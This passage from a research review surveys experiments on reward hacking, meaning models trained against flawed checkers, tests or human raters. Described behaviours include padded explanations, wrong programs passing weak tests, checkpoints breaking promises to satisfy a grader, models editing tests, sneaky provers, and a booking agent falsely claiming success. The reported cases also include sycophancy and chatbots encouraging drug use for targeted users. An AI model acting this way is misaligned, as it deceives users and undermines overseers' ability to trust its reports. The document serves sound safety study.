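Arunkumar and colleagues then built several worse checkers. Before training, they measured each checker's *selection error*, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ, counting ties as half. They trained the same model against each checker for 150 steps and computed its true score on 96 cases from policies not used in training. The model's true score on these cases was 0.731 at the start.

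| Checker used in training | Selection error before training | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact score for a policy with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Exact score, with some similar features merged | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
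| Exact score, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The checker that tests only whether the cited features settle the decision does not penalize padding, so a padded explanation can get full marks even when most of its reasons are irrelevant. This makes it a convincing fake for this checker. It scores no higher than a precise explanation but is much easier to produce, because citing every feature always works and doesn't require knowing which ones matter. In the first run, the checker's score reached 0.940 on the test cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features during training rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other run. The recall-only checker, which also does not penalize padding, ended with a score of 0.974 and a true score of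 0.692.

The checker that looks only at the stated decision has a selection error of 0.504, so it is no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Training with it still left the true score at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it began. The model almost always stated the right decision, so nearly all its explanations got the same reward. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average, so it had nothing to reinforce on 137 of the 150 steps.

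This does not make a decision-only checker safe. In a second implementation of the experiment, one run with this checker ended 0.094 below the comparable run with the exact checker, about as far below as a run that allowed padding. That gap includes both the improvement the model missed and any real decline.

Checkers that gave the wrong scores but mostly ranked the answers correctly did little or no harm. Removing one important rule from the policy changes 10% of all decisions, and checkers with a missing rule gave scores far below the true ones. Training against them still worked about as well as training against the exact score, because the method mostly uses the order of the answers. A language model judge also did well, with a selection error of 0.09 and a final true score of 0.865. The one partial exception was a run with merged features, which ended 0.065 below the average for the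 exact checker.

Once each feature had a 15% chance of being misread, random errors lowered the true score about as much as padding did. But the number of citations did not grow consistently, and the noisy checker underrated the model instead of overrating it. A lower true score alone therefore doesn't show that fakes have spread, because a poor training signal can also cause it.

Across 13 runs, the true score fell short of the score from exact training by roughly $\beta s u$, where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps on which rewards differed. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the same $s$ and $u$, overrating lowers the true score more because it gives the model something easy to move towards, whereas underrating mostly wastes good examples.

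The second implementation reproduced the direction of these effects but not their size. The checker that allowed padding did worse than the exact one in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The shortfall was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. One of their tests suggests that the model's skill affects the size of the shortfall. Giving the model Phi-3.5-mini more initial training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764 and the shortfall from 0.017 to 0.087.

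The padding also carried over to real access policies that the model had never seen. The model cited almost every feature, and its precision was only 0.702, tied for the lowest of all the models tested. Its combined score of 0.779 was still the highest, because so many features were relevant to these policies that citing nearly all of them scored well. Combining precision and recall into one number can therefore hide padding, even when the measure is exact.

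### Weak and strong tests for the same programs

Padding spread within 150 steps, but an experiment with software tests found no such growth. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models to write short Python programs for MBPP, a set of simple programming problems with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang rewarded some models for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra tests. Both groups had the same 250 problems, random seeds and computing budget. Zhang then used the extra tests to measure how well both groups did on new problems.

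In the main experiment, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Some of the extra tests are faulty, so failing them does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 such programs under written rules and found that 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The figure was 69% under an earlier version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang accounted for more faults in the tests. For two other model families, the figures were 45% and 63%.

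The weak tests thus rewarded many wrong programs, but training did not make these more common among the programs that passed. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share was already at this level in the first steps. Compared with the models trained with strong tests, those trained with weak tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward during training but did only 0.20 points worse on new problems, with a one-sided 95% interval whose upper limit was 0.75 points.

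The training method helps to explain this. For each problem, training compares eight programs, as in the padding experiment. A right program and a wrong one that both pass get the same reinforcement. Wrong programs have an advantage only when no right program in the group passes, which happened in 12% of the groups with at least one pass. This resembles the yes-or-no case of the worked model, where searching harder leaves the share of fakes unchanged. The untrained models also made the same mistakes, and 9 of 11 persistent errors were at least as common among their false positives as among the trained models'.

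Because the errors were there from the start, Zhang could predict where they would appear. Zhang used sixteen sample programs per problem, written before training, to estimate how often wrong programs would pass. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with what happened in training. On problems where this check had found a weakness, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

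The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. With five runs per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to 1.5 points on new problems. Zhang also ran two of the three model families for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is fairly strong evidence of no growth for one family, but for the other, the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

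Wrong programs from larger models may also be harder to recognize. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to rate programs without running them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.89 at separating the small model's wrong programs from right ones, but only 0.62 on wrong programs it had written itself. A second large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about equally badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from DeepSeek's bias towards its own work. The test was exploratory and included only two large models.

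### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

When a search keeps the highest-scoring answer, it can select a fake even if fakes are rare. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests a remedy for this problem in best-of-$n$ selection. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model picked one. The hidden measure was whether the final answer was correct.

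Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar answer. They train a second network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal activations. The network does this well on answers like those it has seen and badly on others, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. If $\hat r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\alpha(x,y)$ is the second network's squared error, the search picks the answer with the highest

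$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A limit on KL divergence applies to the whole distribution of outputs, whereas this penalty applies to each answer separately.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best number of samples and with 512 samples. GSM8K contains school-level math problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

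| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy rose and then fell on all three tests, and on BIG-Bench Hard it nearly collapsed. Yu and colleagues give the example of a problem about how much laundry several people do. The reward model ranked one long, step-by-step answer first out of 1,000, although it gave 50 pounds instead of the correct 100. With the penalty, that answer fell to 996th. It also lacked the required format, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it counted as unfamiliar, so the penalty may have detected the missing format rather than the mistake.

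On the two harder tests, the penalty worked best without the reward model, even though the penalty contains no direct information about whether an answer is correct. Adding the reward model's scores gave worse results than simply choosing the most typical answer. Like a KL penalty, this one does not help when the correct answer is unusual, and it would miss a fake that looks just like typical answers. It also depends on the second network reproducing activations poorly for unfamiliar answers. Larger versions of that network were more accurate but slightly worse at preventing fakes, because they reproduced those activations too.

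### Models that adjust to the grader

In all these experiments, as with the robot hand, fakes could spread even if the model had no representation of the checker. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested whether newer models adjust their behavior to the *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, a user asks a model for a random odd number. A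 stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

A model may recognize such a prompt as a test, so Højmark and colleagues used further training to change what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. The grader's preference has to conflict with someone else's, because otherwise a model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users want it too.

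Researchers checked the method by training three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the model trained to please users favored users over the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed little during training.

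In another test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but cannot finish its task without that tool. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
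| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test with such a grader would have made it look better. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar result.

Training that rewarded cheating also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research, another safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. For one coding style, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

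The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. The promise test also does not count convincing fakes, because the grader described in the documents rewarded finishing the task by any means, so a broken promise did not deceive it. The model's behavior did follow the grader, which is a reason to expect fakes when the grader can be fooled.

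### Conditions under which fakes spread

Padding spread because it scored higher than the model's ordinary explanations. Wrong programs that passed the weak tests earned only the same reward as correct ones, and they did not spread. The effect of training therefore depends on whether moving towards fakes would raise the model's current score. The size of a checker's selection error is not enough to determine this. The decision-only checker had by far the largest selection error, but it gave almost all explanations the same reward.

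A yes-or-no label can still lead to mostly fake results if fakes are common at the start. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran simple search and learning algorithms on a pool of prepared answers, many of which exploited bugs in the checker. One math checker accepted any response whose first number was correct, even if the final answer was wrong. Searching against this checker gave an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct by a stricter check. When the search used the strict checker instead, the average reward and the fraction of correct answers were both 0.76. Exploits were so common in the pool that a search found one within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. The experiment shows what a bad checker can do when fakes are common, but it doesn't measure how often a language model would write them.

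The model also has to be able to produce the fakes. Phi-3.5-mini hardly exploited the padding checker until it had more initial training. In best-of-$n$ selection, high-scoring wrong answers became dominant only as the number of samples grew.

The share of wrong programs stayed flat in Zhang's experiment, where the models made ordinary mistakes and did not adjust their programs to the tests. A reward-seeking model could start to tailor its programs to the tests it expects, and once-rare wrong programs could then become common, even under a yes-or-no label. None of these experiments tested a reward-seeking model with a yes-or-no label.

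## Experiments with human judges

To count the fakes that fool people, researchers usually choose tasks with known answers and give human judges too little time to work out the answers.

### Reading questions and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a language model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage in front of them but only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 to read all of it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the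 benchmark's tests, 34 on average. The judges were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter models on stand-ins for human approval. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. But judges in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded every program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one judge and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

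The judges then rated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
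| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more often than a coin flip would have been. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong does not explain the increase.

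Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so a few gullible judges could not have produced this result. On programs, the judges spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier either.

The reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to have caused the increase in false positives. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less.

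The judges in these experiments accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs produced before training, while the robot hand's judge accepted one bad attempt in 10,000. Fooling these judges therefore did not require an unusual trick, and training made ordinary mistakes more convincing.

### How the mistakes became convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its errors about cause and effect were subtler. It defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree. In other cases it quoted real fragments of the passage that only seemed to support its answer, which could fool even a judge who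 checked the quotation.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The earlier program was divided into clear parts, so a judge could find the mistake by reading it. The trained model's program used tangled, nested loops, so the judge relied on tests instead, and the program passed every test the judge used. On average, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex structure after training. They also contained fewer of the errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

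Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Their probe did little better than chance on the model trained for approval, although a similar probe almost perfectly detects flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

### The missing passages

The reading results have a serious problem, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, the reward models could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

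The model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. The auditors asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages did not. When the auditors repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

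When neither the model nor the evaluator can determine the right answer, the model guesses and is right about half the time. Training cannot raise its reward by making it right more often, only by making its arguments more plausible, which helps wrong answers as much as right ones.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. The reward and the accuracy rose together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

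Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they ran another version with the new model and instructions but left the passages incomplete. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the model needed the full passages to learn the task. But the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone does not explain it. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too.

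The auditors counted a result as reward hacking only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that accuracy stayed about the same while people accepted more of the mistakes. The audit used no human judges, so it could not show whether this still happens in the corrected setup. It also reran only one of the three settings, the one with the Chatbot Arena reward model, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

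The programming experiment had milder faults. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its effect. The experiment is therefore the stronger half of the original evidence, although it had only ten judges and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

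In a reply published with the audit, Wen and colleagues defend the missing passages as part of the design. They argue that people with little time cannot check a long text against every argument, so a reward model without the text simulates their situation. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They call the deception unintended because they never told the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

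The auditors object that the paper never mentions these choices. In the earlier experiments that inspired the design, judges also lacked the full text, but they had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. The reward models had neither, and unlike the human judges in the final test, they could not search the passage for a quotation.

Much of this dispute is about whether the setup counts as standard RLHF. The reading experiment provides reasonable evidence about a model that does not know the answer and learns from an evaluator who cannot check it. It provides little evidence about ordinary training, in which a model can often find the right answer and gains by doing so. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and note that feedback from product users has already had this effect.

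### Rewarding convincing mistakes

Another way to study fakes is to train a model to produce them on purpose. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school math problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions. A smaller one, the *verifier*, estimates whether they are correct without seeing the right answer. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

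The aim is a prover and a verifier with two properties. *Completeness* means a helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind, so no such prover can produce a convincing fake. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the game, a stable outcome exists exactly when both properties hold, though real models can only approximate them.

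Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then practices two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem, the prover's reward is

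$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward penalizes unconvincing solutions in either role, so sneaky solutions have to look about as good as helpful ones. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness, or incorrectness for the sneaky role, ahead of being convincing. The two kinds of solution then developed different styles, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of the mistakes.

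OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 but wrote that five times nine is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic was correct, so a reader who checks only the calculations will find nothing wrong.

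To see whether people noticed such mistakes, Kirchner and colleagues showed sneaky solutions to human judges with a one-minute time limit. The judges' accuracy fell from round to round, so solutions that were harder for the small verifier were also harder for people. But this was a pilot study with only ten judges. Because they saw the rounds in order over about a month, fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would have hidden some of it.

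The evidence for the helpful prover is stronger. It comes from nearly 16,000 verdicts by 75 judges, four of whom the researchers excluded for doing no better than chance. The judges had 45 seconds per solution and saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones in random order. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the original model, even though the helpful prover solved more problems.

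Training a model only for correct answers made people worse at judging its solutions. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and according to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. This happened because the reward, though perfect for the final answer, did not cover the explanation. This did not make the model's outputs worse, but it would be a problem if someone later relied on human verdicts about them.

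Training the helpful prover improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose to avoid it by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to translate its solution into a form that is easy to check.

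The sneaky prover shows that a model can find mistakes that are hard for people to catch when it is rewarded for making them, but not that ordinary training would find them. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version closer to RLHF, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct. With enough training, the prover's accuracy collapsed as it learned to exploit the verifier, but people's accuracy at judging its solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This comparison comes from the same small pilot study, so it could easily have missed an effect.

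Retraining on the sneaky solutions made the verifiers more robust, and larger verifiers generally improved faster. After the first round, new attackers could no longer fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily. All of this requires knowing the right answers, which the researchers use to sort the solutions into correct and incorrect ones.

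### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political conversations offer much more data about optimizing for an effect on people, though the effect is persuasion rather than approval. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models. The model tried to move them towards a given position on one of 707 political issues, and they rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with others who had no such conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

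For the preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection applies about four bits of optimization per reply. In open models that the researchers had trained for general conversation, it raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

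Post-training raised persuasion by as much as 51%. Instructing models to focus on facts and evidence raised it by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points, and this too lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. Under this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combination therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

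The experiments do not support the conclusion that people find false claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate, but its conversations did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

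*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, also warns against inferring that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones. It suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts when it needs many claims, and start to use weaker material. If so, false claims spread for the same reason padding did in the experiment on explaining access policies. Both score as well as genuine content, and at some point both are easier to produce.

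Imitation had different effects from selection. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the same open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion did not change significantly.

Participants said how far they agreed with a political opinion, so none of these numbers are false positive rates. A person can change their mind for good reasons after a conversation that contains some errors. The experiments show that selecting replies for their effect on people can make the replies less accurate, but they don't show how many false claims people believed.

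### Judges who never learn the answer

Human judges may have an advantage over a fixed program because they can become suspicious. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

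The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Learned the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one the participant was unsure about | yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: one the participant was unsure about | no | 90% | 89% |
| 3: one the participant was sure about and had right | yes | 67% | 21% |
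| 3: one the participant was sure about and had right | no | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the answers relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. For people who didn't learn them, four wrong arguments in a row made no clear difference to how much they relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be chance, but every switch in the third experiment was a mistake, because participants had started with the right answer. Their initial confidence averaged 95%.

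Both the assistant's authority and its arguments mattered. Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer. Across all conditions of that experiment, 17% switched after a hint and 42% after a conversation with the assistant.

This limits how much protection suspicion can give. Someone who rates outputs without learning which ones were wrong may keep accepting the same kind of mistake, as a fixed program would. But Jones and colleagues instructed ordinary models to argue for assigned answers and did not optimize any model against these participants. The experiment therefore measures how easily people are misled and does not test whether training models on human approval would mislead them.

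Prior knowledge helps people judge an assistant's advice. Jones and colleagues combined first and final conversations from all four experiments, choosing cases where the assistant's track record could not affect the comparison. Assistants won people over 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The gap was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their original answer but only about one point among those who were 50% confident, so the people who most need advice are the least able to tell good advice from bad.

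In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were human. They succeeded 65% of the time when defending a true answer in the final conversation and 33% when defending a false one. The AI model, GPT-5, succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. This suggests that success drops more for people than for AI models when the answer they defend is false, although the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

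Some falsehoods were hard for AI models to defend too. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as large as on day 10. The right answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Jones and colleagues dropped this question and several like it before the fourth experiment. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations.

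## What deployed systems show

Far more people judge commercial chatbots than take part in any experiment. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They asked their own questions and had their own reasons for liking an answer. But usually nobody knows whether the answers they liked were correct, and once a company has changed a product for everyone, there are no users of the old version left to compare them with.

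A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may believe it is an honest assessment, or may know it is flattery and enjoy it. The answer is a convincing fake only in the first case, though it may still be bad for the user in the second.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

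OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

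Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

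OpenAI's A/B tests have a comparison group, but they measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same judgments that the new reward signal came from. The test was therefore likely to miss the same flaws as the reward signal. The expert testers judged the model in a different way and noticed that something seemed off.

Many users also recognized the flattery and complained about it within days, so for them it was not a convincing fake.

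A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. The answer was harmful, but it was what the user had asked for. Praise for a weak business plan, by contrast, would be a fake if the user took it as an honest opinion. OpenAI has not published figures on how many users took such praise as honest. It also changed several things at once without reporting a test of each, so its explanation is an informed guess.

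### Simulated users

Experiments with simulated users can isolate the effect of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on these ratings and then ran new conversations. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds, and larger models from another family gave similar results.

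| What the user wants | What the model learned to do | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| To book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | No, the user cannot see the error |
| Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | Yes, encouragement is what the user wants |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | Only if the user already knows them |
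| An answer to a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Mostly, since the agreement is open |

The false booking is clearly a convincing fake, because the user approves of a booking that does not exist. When a system encourages a harmful habit, the user usually likes the encouragement and knows what it is. Advice that leaves out the drawbacks is closer to a fake, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic because the harmful choice gave the simulated users a good experience.

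Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug abuse, so the researchers also tested a version in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged their drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

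Filtering the training data had mixed results. When another model removed conversations it considered harmful, the booking agent stopped lying about successful bookings. But training then favored a less obvious tactic that the filter missed, and the agent learned to steer users away from booking at all.

These results depend on feedback that the researchers designed to be exploitable. The experiment shows that a small amount of such feedback can be enough, but not how much real users give.

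### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. Suppose that every answer either agrees with the mistake ($A = 1$) or corrects it ($A = 0$). Under the worked model's weighting $e^{br}$, where $b$ is the strength of optimization and $r$ the reward, training changes the probability of agreement on a given prompt by

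$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{br})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{br}]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections.

When optimization is weak, the change is approximately

$$b\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $p$ is the original probability of agreement and the last two terms are average rewards. If agreement earns one point more on average and $b$ is 0.1, a model that agreed half the time will do so 2.5 percentage points more often. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will do so just 0.1 points more often.

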